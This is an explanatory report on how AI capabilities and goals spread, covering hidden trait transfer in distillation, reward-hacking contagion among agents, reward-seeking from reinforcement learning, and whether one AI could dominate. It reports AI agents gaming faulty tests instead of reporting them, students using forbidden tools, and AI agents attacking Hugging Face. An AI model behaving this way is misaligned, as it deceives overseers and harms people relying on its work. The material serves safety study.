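Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks gives others little time to prepare, and later fixes can't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Government reviews may not help much either. The White House has a voluntary scheme to review certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), it reportedly did not cover open ones as of August.

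Defenders benefit from open weights too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

A shortage of chips does little to prevent this kind of use, because it requires few copies of a model. In AISI's tests, one long attempt to break into the simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. A criminal can afford many attempts at these prices. But a company that wants to automate AI research, or a government that wants AI to do most of its work, has to run an enormous number of copies for months. Released weights can therefore give thousands of people a capable AI to use for their own ends, while most computing power is still used for the goals of the few who own the chips.

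## When a capability is copied, does the goal come with it?

A model's weights hold its dispositions along with its capabilities. If training gave the model a goal, every copy starts with that goal, whether or not the new owner knows about it.

Copying a model's weights usually copies its goal too. The owner can still change the goal by fine-tuning the copy or by putting it in a scaffold with other instructions and memories.

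Distillation is harder to judge. The student's developer picks the questions and can throw out any answer that looks biased or harmful, but experiments since 2025 have shown that a student trained only on solutions to mathematics problems can pick up much more than mathematics.

### Owls in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested whether a teacher can pass on a preference through data that has nothing to do with it. Their main experiment has five steps:

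1. The researchers write an instruction into a language model's prompt that makes it favour owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They give the teacher short lists of numbers to continue.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences. The student is the same model as the teacher but never receives the instruction about owls.
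5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student trained on number sequences from a teacher with no favourite. The control was needed because fine-tuning on numbers could itself change how a model talks about animals.

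Harmful behaviour spread in the same way. One teacher behaved harmfully in many situations after being fine-tuned on insecure code. A student trained on numbers this teacher generated also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The results were similar when the teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and the researchers kept only those that were correct and looked harmless.

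The filter might have missed some hints, so Cloud and colleagues searched for them. They read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it could pick up the preference from them. None of these methods reliably revealed the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect, so the signal seems to lie in patterns across the sequence and not in the numbers' meaning.

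The teacher's preference for owls came from its prompt, not its weights, but distillation still trained it into the student's weights. Distillation can therefore pass on dispositions that copying or stealing the teacher's weights alone would not.

The copying is imprecise, however. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which covers 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, students also came to favour things similar to the teacher's favourite, and their liking for these often increased more than their liking for the favourite itself. Some preferences don't transfer at all. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), students didn't pick up a liking for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. This is apparently because adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal state, which can produce a liking for other animals, didn't work for these four.

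Whether a preference transfers also depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats. When training could change every weight freely, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When training was confined to a very small set of added weights, a common way to save memory, the figure was 87%. They suspect that the restriction pushes the student towards simple changes, and that a general liking for cats may be simpler than many separate adjustments to how it continues numbers. Unrestricted training also transferred the preference, but needed far more data.

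### Why the same starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. It assumes that the teacher and student start from identical weights and that training has moved the teacher only slightly. The student then takes one sufficiently small step of gradient descent, which adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. This step cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever inputs the researchers use.

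The proof is short if we measure the error by squared differences. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, and let J be a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. The student's step is then ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number that sets the step size. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, we multiply the two together:

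Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction unless JΔ is zero. In that case, the teacher's change did not affect these outputs.

A made-up model with two weights, a and b, shows how training on numbers can pass on a liking for owls. The model outputs a + b on the number task and b on the animal question, where a higher value means a stronger liking for owls. The teacher and student both start with a and b at 0, and then training raises the teacher's b to 0.2. The teacher now outputs 0.2 on the number task, while the student still outputs 0. Training the student to match the teacher on this task raises both of its weights to 0.1, because they affect the output equally. The student now also outputs 0.2 on the number task, and its liking for owls has risen to 0.1, although its training never included the animal question.

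Suppose instead that the student starts with a at 0.5 and b at 0. Its output on the number task is too high, so training lowers both weights by 0.15. The student again matches the teacher on numbers, but the same data has pushed its liking for owls the wrong way, to −0.15. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the starting point matters because when the teacher and student share one, the same adjustment to a weight has the same effect on both.

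The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests the effect over many steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had one output for each digit and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting weights was trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It never trained on a digit, yet it recognised 55% of digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

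On 78% of the steps, the student also got better at recognising digits. Each gain was tiny, because the direction that improved the student's match to the spare outputs was almost unrelated to the direction that improved digit recognition, but the gains added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of every step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. Recognising digits is a capability, so this hidden route can pass on skills as well as preferences.

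Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, ran similar tests on small conventional networks, for comparison with quantum ones. Transfer weakened when the teacher had moved far from the shared starting point, and when the student could copy only outputs that had little to do with the hidden behaviour. In one test, they trained a teacher to mistake trousers for sandals, and the student copied only its answers about digits. Practically none of the mistake transferred in a type of network common in image recognition, but about 40% of it did in a simpler type.

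### Between model families

The theorem does not cover models with different starting weights, and in the first experiments the effect nearly disappeared when the weights differed. Number sequences from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not of a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Most pairs of different GPT models did not show the effect either. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the Nature version of the paper, states the condition slightly more loosely than the first version, saying that the two base models must be the same or "behaviourally matched".

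*Subliminal Learning Across Models* has since reported transfer between families, using ordinary text instead of numbers. Google's Gemma 3 12B was told to favour something, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, while answering open-ended questions. The researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to the favoured subject, even indirectly. Students from the Qwen and OLMo families, trained on the remaining answers, still came to favour it. This may be a different effect, though. Feng and colleagues note that people and AI judges can often tell from such text what the teacher favoured, so a student from any family could learn the preference from the meaning of the words.

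Number sequences leave much less room for meaning. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, used them to test whether more data makes a student more likely to pick up its teacher's favourite animal. Within one model family, it clearly did. With 1,000 sequences, the student's preference for the teacher's favourite rose more than its preference for any other animal in only 2 of 16 cases, and a teacher that favoured tigers might produce a student that favoured lions. With 40,000 sequences, the teacher's favourite gained the most in 14 of the 16. Repeating a small set of sequences had much less effect than adding new ones.

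Another teacher was prompted to be evil. After training on 40,000 of its number sequences, students gave unsafe answers to 33.7% of open-ended questions, compared with 2.0% for the control. A third teacher was trained on school mathematics, and students trained only on its number sequences improved at mathematics problems.

Between model families, preferences for animals and plants transferred more weakly and less reliably, but still tended to grow with the amount of data. Identity transferred most clearly. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher in its prompt that it was GPT, removed every mention of the name from its output, and trained a Gemma student on that data. After 100,000 examples, the student's top-ranked answer when asked who it was was GPT. The same happened with four other names, each within 100,000 examples. Feng and colleagues also found transfer between different base models,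 but it was weak.

Even 100,000 short sequences are far less data than the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude, so laboratory results could understate how much passes between model families in practice. But companies also mix data from many sources and continue training afterwards, which could dilute or overwrite a faint signal.

### Capability and disposition in the same students

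Companies distil rivals' models to get useful skills, so the most relevant experiments use ordinary questions and measure capability and disposition together. Two studies from October 2026 did this with teacher and student models from different families.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of each of two teacher models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. One version learned to accept harm to people in order to get a job done, and the other learned to avoid such harm. This training took only 22 short scenarios with opposite endings and left the teachers' general abilities almost unchanged. All versions then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly, and trained three smaller models on the correct solutions.

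They then put each student in charge of an imaginary operation, where it had to choose between meeting its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. Where a column below has two figures, the first is for the student of the harm-avoiding teacher and the second is for the student of the harm-accepting teacher.

| Teacher | Student | Science score before | Science score after | Choices that avoid harm | Gap in points |
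|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 56.0% / 57.9% | 58.7% / 31.0% | 28 |
| | Ministral-8B | 38.6% | 44.5% / 44.5% | 34.2% / 18.9% | 15 |
| | Granite-4.1-8B | 60.2% | 64.2% / 64.1% | 51.5% / 28.1% | 23 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5% | 54.0% / 51.3% | 44.3% / 30.8% | 14 |
| | Ministral-8B | 38.6% | 44.5% / 42.6% | 16.4% / 10.4% | 6 |
| | Granite-4.1-8B | 60.2% | 66.8% / 60.7% | 30.7% / 30.3% | 0 |

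The two Qwen teachers differed by 31 points, so Qwen2.5-7B inherited most of the difference. When Tang and Yen repeated the training with two other random seeds, its gaps were 19 and 23 points, still well over half the teachers' difference. But a capability can also be copied without the goal. Granite gained more than six points in science from the harm-avoiding Mistral teacher, yet its choices about harm were almost the same whichever Mistral teacher it learned from. Tang and Yen did not establish why this pairing was so different.

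Distillation can change a student's disposition even if nobody has tampered with the teacher. The unmodified Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 51% of cases. After distillation from it, the three students avoided harm in 46%, 25% and 45% of cases, up from 35%, 14% and 24%. Practice in careful reasoning may explain some of this, but distillation from the unmodified Mistral teacher had no such consistent effect.

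The disposition that transferred was also fairly narrow. Students of harm-accepting teachers were not consistently more willing to help users with harmful requests, a different kind of safety behaviour.

The two Qwen teachers were trained differently, but they would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2% of positions. The tokens at these positions were mostly ordinary words, such as "how" and "hold", or formatting. When Tang and Yen left these positions out of the training, Granite's gap fell from 23 points to about 10, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 28 to 20. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't shrink the gap. A gap also remained when another model rewrote all the solutions in its own words.

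The teacher doesn't have to write the text for this to happen. In another test, students wrote their own answers to the knowledge questions, and a Qwen teacher only scored how likely it would have been to write the same words. Students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers still ended up 7 to 9 points apart. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that harmful behaviour also passed this way between models with the same starting weights. When they kept the teacher fixed and changed the data, the data affected how much harmful behaviour the student inherited, but the teacher determined which kinds of task it appeared in. A developer who fully controls the questions therefore still has only partial control over what the student inherits.

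In the other October study, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on answers to American opinion surveys, so that each copy agreed mainly with one of two groups that differed in party, education or religion. These teacher models then answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets: common-sense puzzles, general exam questions and school mathematics. The team trained smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on those answers, then gave them the opinion surveys.

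To measure transfer, Liu and colleagues took all of a student's survey answers that matched either group's majority, and calculated the share A that matched the first group's. The preference gap is

A(student of the first group's teacher) − A(student of the second group's teacher).

The gap was positive for every student model, every pair of groups and every set of questions, including mathematics. It also appeared on survey questions that the teachers had not been trained on. Transfer was weakest to the Qwen student, which has 1.7 billion weights, but how the teacher had acquired its opinions affected transfer more than the choice of student did.

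Both studies found clearer transfer between model families than the number-sequence experiments did. A worked solution offers many more choices of wording and reasoning than a list of numbers, and some of those choices probably have the same meaning across models.

### Habits that spread without training

Agents can also pick up a habit from one another while their weights stay fixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so no correct solution could pass them all. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the faulty test's expected output. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

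Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Vaid gives two likely reasons, that an accepted cheat seems to act as permission and that any cheat shows other agents a method that passes the test.

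Cheating also spread through larger groups. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels showing which code had passed. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when planted honest agents said nothing, but stayed at 12% when they warned the others about the faulty test.

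The habit of cheating was mostly a response to the conversation, and it largely disappeared when the conversation ended. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent's record had been empty. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 submissions for the second problem was a cheat.

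Whether the cheat was copied also depended on the receiving model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not be true of other Anthropic models, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. But the Opus 5.5 result shows that agents can share a working record without all picking up the same habit.

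A longer-lasting record could make such habits more permanent. Self-improving agents keep files of what has worked, and a cheat that raises a score could be recorded as a success. Vaid's result with the notes suggests that this doesn't happen easily. It is still unknown whether a cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a shared memory or training data.

### How much of this concerns goals?

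An AI that names owls as its favourite animal doesn't necessarily do anything for owls. Cloud and colleagues caution that the traits they chose were simple. A goal would have to shape what the AI does in many situations, including ones where it has to plan or give something up.

The choices about harm in Tang and Yen's study come closer, because the student has to give up part of its objective to protect people. Tang and Yen also gave students tools and made the permitted way of doing a task fail repeatedly. Students of the harm-accepting teacher then used a forbidden tool more often, at least when the tool's name made the harm obvious. But these are separate decisions in short scenarios. None of the studies gave a teacher a long-term aim and checked whether the student pursued it over weeks of work.

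People who distil a model tend to train the new model further, which can change what it learned from the original. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of fine-tuning on a balanced mix of opinions could remove a preference completely. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, another common method, left much more of the preference in place. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore the balance, whatever mix of opinions they used.

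Inherited harmfulness may be easier to remove. Askin and colleagues reversed most of it by training on harmless examples or by distilling from a harmless teacher. The examples usually worked whatever their subject. Tang and Yen had less success. Training on pairs of answers made all their students avoid harm more often, but students of the harm-accepting Qwen teacher still avoided it less often than students of the unmodified teacher. The gap was 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B students and 7 for Granite students. Fine-tuning on safety examples almost erased the difference, but only because both kinds of student then accepted harm nearly every time.

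Later training may not fully overwrite a disposition, even when the model's survey answers look balanced or reversed. Liu and colleagues trained some models towards one group and later towards the other. When they fine-tuned these models on the first group's answers again, 62% to 83% of the relevant answers flipped back. In models that had agreed with the same group throughout, fine-tuning on the other group's answers flipped only 25% to 28%. So it may be easier to restore a disposition that seems to have gone than to create a new one.

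How much of its teacher's goal a distilled model keeps therefore depends largely on what its developer does next. A developer that has its own aims for the model and trains hard for them will probably replace most of what the model inherited. A disposition is more likely to survive if nobody looks for it and it doesn't interfere with later training.

Methods that spread as text are different, because an AI can read about them without training on another model's output. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, a model that only had the teacher's numbers in its prompt did not reliably pick up the teacher's preference. A method such as making several attempts at a task and picking the best doesn't depend on its inventor's goal, and it is useful to an AI with any goal.

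Text can still contain a goal, for instance in a scaffold's standing instructions or in notes on what counts as success. But such goals are usually written in plain language, so the new owner can find and delete them. When a company reads a rival's paper and uses the method to train a model on its own data, it can gain the capability without the rival's model directly influencing the new model's goal.

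## Does spread leave many goals or few?

Suppose ten AI developers have equal resources, each has an AI with a different goal, and one developer finds a large improvement. The number of goals that remain a few years later depends on whether the improvement spreads and in what form. Developers who read about the method can use it without changing their own AIs' goals, but those who copy the improved AI's weights usually copy its goal too.

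### Counting goals by the resources behind them

The effective number of goals is

N = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …),

where each p is the share of all AI resources, such as computing power, that works towards one goal. Economists use the same formula to count the competitors that matter in a market. Squaring makes small shares count for very little. When ten goals have a tenth of the resources each, the squares add up to 0.1 and N is 10.

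The table applies the formula to the ten developers, with invented numbers.

| What happens to the improvement | Resources behind each goal | Effective number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone learns the method and shares stay equal | Ten goals with 10% each | 10 |
| The leader keeps it and outgrows the rest | 91%, and nine goals with 1% each | 1.2 |
| Eight others switch to the leader's system and keep its goal | 90% and 10% | 1.2 |
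| Eight switch, and four of them replace the goal by fine-tuning | 50%, and five goals with 10% each | 3.3 |
| Eight switch, and all of them replace the goal | Ten goals with 10% each | 10 |

Total secrecy and nearly universal copying leave the same number of goals here. How much the other systems copy matters less than what they copy and what they do to it afterwards.

The formula also shows that many small users add little to N. If three companies each have 30% of the resources and a thousand hobbyists share the remaining 10%, there may be 1,003 goals, but N is 3.7.

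One weakness is that the formula treats any two goals as either identical or completely different. Ecologists count species in a similar way, and they have a version that accounts for similarity. It replaces the sum of squares with the sum of pᵢpⱼsᵢⱼ over all pairs, where sᵢⱼ runs from 0 for goals with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. Ten equally strong goals with a similarity of 0.9 between every pair then count as 1.1 goals, not 10. But there is no agreed way to measure s for AI goals, so the simple version is easier to reason with.

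### Five reasons to expect similar AIs

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the AIs in use during a takeoff would probably be much alike, even if the takeoff was slow and involved many organisations. He gave five reasons:

1. Training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it. A developer that has trained one can therefore afford to run many copies, and will adapt it to new jobs instead of training a new AI for each.
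2. Most other organisations will find it far cheaper to buy or license that AI than to train a competitor.
3. Those that do compete, such as a government that won't rely on another country's AI, will imitate the method that has already worked, because a failed training run is very expensive.
4. Developers will use the first advanced AI to help build its successors, which will tend to resemble it. Where they don't, they will probably still reuse its training methods.
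5. Smaller and more reckless developers will eventually be able to build an equivalent of the first advanced AI, but by then the leading systems will be much better.

The AI industry has since developed largely in line with the first three reasons. Most companies that use AI rent or download a model, and developers that train their own use similar designs and quickly imitate successful methods. The fifth reason looks weaker, because open-weight models that anyone can fine-tune are only months behind the leading models.

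Hubinger cared most about whether AIs would be similarly aligned. He expected that either nearly all of them would pursue the goals people intended or nearly all would fail to, and he based several conclusions about risk on this expectation.

### Shared algorithms, different fine-tuning

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that it makes little sense to call AIs alike without saying in what respect. He expected them to have similar algorithms but very different fine-tuning data. In his view, Hubinger's first three reasons support only the claim that AIs will have similar algorithms, and the fourth shows only that similar alignment would last once it existed. Hubinger still needed to show that similar algorithms lead to similar alignment. Shah rejected that link because he thought alignment depends a good deal on fine-tuning, which varies with the task. He did expect AIs to end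 up similarly aligned, but for a different reason, which was that people would work to make them so.

Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough to do every task its users need, fine-tuning or a clever prompt only selects which task it does. He called this "task location", and didn't expect it to change whether the system was really trying to do what it was asked. The expensive training that makes a system general would be much the same across systems, so their alignment would be too. Shah asked whether this was already true of GPT-3, the leading language model at the time. Hubinger thought it would apply to systems that pursue an objective fairly coherently, but said he was quite uncertain.

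Later experiments show that fine-tuning can do more than locate a task. For example, training on insecure code made one of the teachers in the distillation experiments broadly harmful. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a model that Owain Evans and colleagues trained in this way in 2025, which recommended that a bored user try expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. These results favour Shah's side of the argument.

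Training data may also be growing more varied. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes Chetan Rane, who manages products at a company that supplies training data to several developers. Rane said models differed much more than a year earlier because some developers now concentrate on coding, others on business customers and others on consumers. His company sells specialised training, so he has an interest in this view. He was also talking about skills, and a model that is good at accounting can have the same goal as one that is good at booking tickets.

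Hubinger and Shah were arguing about whether alignment would be uniform across AIs, which is slightly different from how many goals the AIs would have. If every AI is perfectly aligned with its own user, alignment is uniform, but the AIs work towards as many different outcomes as their users want. Misaligned AIs could have less varied goals. Hubinger thought developers who used the same training process would usually get similar unintended goals, because training favours the ones that are simplest to learn. So even if he is right that alignment will be uniform, the effective number of goals could be large or small, depending on whether alignment succeeds.

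### Do larger models vary less?

Statistics offers a separate argument for likeness. Imagine training the same kind of network many times, each time with a different sample of data and different random starting weights. The average squared error of its predictions splits into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far the networks' average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how widely the networks' predictions scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the data that no network could predict. In 2020 Yang and colleagues, and separately Adlam and Pennington, found that variance in neural networks rises with size, reaches a peak and then falls. Textbooks used to teach that larger models have more variance, because they pick up accidents of their training sample. Beyond the peak, larger networks trained in the same way make more similar predictions.

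Even before training, most possible weights for a network produce simple behaviour. Training may therefore tend to find a similar simple solution whatever the starting weights or exact training settings.

We can't yet conclude much about goals from either finding. The peak comes at about the size where a network can fit its training data perfectly. Language models often have fewer weights than training tokens, so it isn't clear that they are past the peak. The experiments also tested networks on data like their training data. Two AIs with different goals could behave identically on such data and differ only in a situation new to both. Most importantly, variance measures how much repeated runs of one training recipe differ, so we can't use it to predict how alike two companies' models will be if they are fine-tuned for different purposes.

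### What reinforcement learning favours

Developers with different purposes might still end up with similar goals if their training rewards the same general strategy. Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection, since it makes behaviour that earns reward more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology to track this. In its simplest form, the equation is

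change in average trait = covariance(reward, trait)/average reward.

Suppose a fifth of a model's attempts at a task have some trait, such as working out how the answer will be scored. Those attempts get an average reward of 0.6 and the rest get 0.4, so the overall average is 0.44. If each kind of attempt's share is scaled in proportion to its reward, the trait's share rises in one round by the covariance between trait and reward divided by the average reward. This is 0.032/0.44, or about 0.07, so the share rises from 20% to 27%.

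Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking* shows this in a small simulated policy trained by GRPO, a common method that generates several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Reward depended only on an action's quality, but traits that tended to occur with high quality still became more common, and those that tended to occur with poor quality became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however useful it might have been.

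Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures how much each training pressure makes a trait more or less common, and they confirmed it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because an AI that works out what the grader rewards, and does it, can score well at programming, accounting or any other graded task.

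An example with invented numbers shows why variety could have this effect. Training lasts 20 rounds, and each round multiplies the weight of every strategy that succeeds by 1.5. Reward-seeking succeeds in every environment. Each environment also has its own trick, which succeeds only there but starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking.

With two environments, each trick gets 10 boosts and reward-seeking gets 20. The ratio of reward-seeking to each trick grows by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, but each trick is still 17 times as common as reward-seeking. With ten environments, each trick gets only two boosts, while reward-seeking still gets 20. The ratio now grows by a factor of 1.5¹⁸, or nearly 1,500, and reward-seeking becomes more common than any of the tricks.

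*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same question, has a similar trade-off. Enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate by the end, however rare it is at the start. The main condition, as a reader's comment points out, is that reward-seeking must transfer between environments better than a model can learn each local skill. If learning to seek reward in programming doesn't make a model more likely to do so in accounting, reward-seeking is only another local skill.

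This pressure could make AIs more alike even if no one copied anything. The leading developers all train on a wide mix of tasks. One company may train more on programming and another more on office work, but a strategy that succeeds at both would have an advantage at each company.

Other features of reinforcement learning help differences to survive. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how a strategy that a model often uses can crowd out an equally good one that it rarely tries, because the more frequent strategy gets more chances to earn reward. Two developers could therefore use the same rewards and still produce models with different strategies if those models started with different habits.

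### How strong is the evidence for reward-seeking?

It is hard to tell whether a model's goal is to get a high score or to do the task well, since both usually lead to the same answer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned each on invented documents in which its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's preferences more.

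The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too short or too uniform to produce it. That explanation would fit the framework, but nobody has tested it.

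Reward-seeking can also be limited to certain situations. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed training tasks they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten, this "Hacker Opus" cheated frequently on graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary model when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot or urged it to escape onto the internet. It complied with such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible.

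Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues more broadly that current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Hacker Opus fits the claim about cheating better than the claim about wanting high scores. An AI that wanted reward above all should look for it everywhere, including in conversations that don't mention a grader. Hacker Opus seems to have had a strong habit triggered by certain cues, rather than a goal.

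### Is "seek my own reward" one goal or many?

If training does make most AIs seek reward, their dispositions would look nearly identical in a survey. But each AI would seek its own reward, just as each person seeks their own health, so their goals would refer to different things. Philosophers call such goals indexical.

If three developers with equal resources each run a million copies of their own model, and all the copies seek reward, the effective number of goals depends on which reward each copy counts as its own.

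| What "my reward" means to the AI | Effective number of goals |
|---|---|
| Reward for this copy | 3,000,000 |
| Reward for any copy of these weights | 3 |
| Reward for any AI at all | 1 |

AIs could also differ in the kind of reward they seek. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an AI that wants high reward for the whole training episode from one that wants a high return on the action it is taking. Other AIs might care about reward in later episodes, which would give them a reason to plan much further ahead. Redwood Research expects the boundaries between these types to be blurry in practice, and doesn't think reward-seekers in the narrow sense are especially likely compared with similar types.

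A high count of goals doesn't necessarily mean much conflict. If an AI breaks into a grading server, it can give every copy of itself full marks, and none of them loses anything. That may be partly why the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they found. Copies would have more reason to compete if they needed the same scarce chips to earn their rewards. An AI that cared about being reinforced, and not just about its score, could even be competing with its own copies under GRPO, which reinforces only attempts that beat the group's average.

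The same ambiguity applies to AIs that each help their own user. Shah used this point against Hubinger's expectation that similar AIs would cooperate easily. He argued that humans are built alike and still fight, and that even two identical programs can clash if each has selfish preferences. Hubinger agreed that AIs aligned with self-interested people would have such preferences. But he thought copies could still cooperate well, and that bargaining between AIs each serving some group of humans would be less dangerous than bargaining with a misaligned AI.

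AIs that share a disposition to seek reward usually still have many different goals. They act as if they had a single goal when one action can satisfy all of them at once.

### Will one AI outgrow the others?

The number of goals can also change after training, as some AIs gain resources and others lose them. In a 2026 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge contrasts "AI monotheism", where one AI ends up controlling everything, with "AI polytheism", where many AIs of roughly equal power compete and cooperate for a long time.

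Like Bostrom, Millidge compares the leader's lead with the speed at which its AI improves. In older scenarios, an AI thinks at the speed of a computer chip, billions of steps a second. Today's language models produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, and training a successor takes three to six months. A developer with a six-month lead would therefore complete only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals reached the point where it started. Millidge adds that an AI could improve its scaffold much faster than its weights, and the experiments with self-improving agents confirm this.

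A small lead might still grow slowly into a large one, because whoever has more resources can usually acquire resources faster. Large human organisations eventually lose this advantage because their members pursue their own interests and communicate badly. Copies of one AI might avoid both problems and keep growing for much longer.

Millidge thinks that coalitions would usually prevent a single AI from becoming dominant. In strategy games with several human players, the weaker ones see the danger and combine against the leader, and the players often end up in two evenly matched blocs. He expects AIs to do the same, so he considers a small group of powerful AIs more likely than a single one, though not with much confidence. The argument requires growth to be slow enough for a coalition to form. It also requires the weaker AIs to want different things from the leader, because copies that share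 its goal would have no reason to join a coalition against it.

### Selection among AIs that copy themselves

If AIs can earn resources and use them to run more copies, those that put most of their resources into copying will become more common. Suppose two groups of AIs with different goals start with equal resources. The first group reinvests everything and doubles its resources every year. The second gives some of what it earns to humans and grows by 90% a year. After 50 years, the first group has (2/1.9)⁵⁰, or about 13, times the resources of the second. The effective number of goals has fallen from 2 to about 1.15, even though no AI has changed its goal or attacked anyone.

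Millidge mentions a common argument that a world of many AIs is worse than a world with one. Even if people align every AI at the start, competition might gradually favour those that do less for humans. He also suggests that AIs' values could drift as they influence one another, and that nearly any random drift would move those values further from what humans want.

However, this kind of selection acts on how an AI behaves now, and many goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI that wants to help humans in the long run could reinvest everything for 50 years and help them afterwards. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that patient AIs with very different final goals might all copy themselves at the same rate. Selection would then remove only impatient goals and goals that forbid rapid copying.

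People also do much of the selecting at present. Developers retire models that sell badly, and customers switch to models that serve them better. This favours AIs that are helpful, or at least seem helpful, which makes their dispositions more alike. The outcomes they pursue still vary as much as their customers' wishes.

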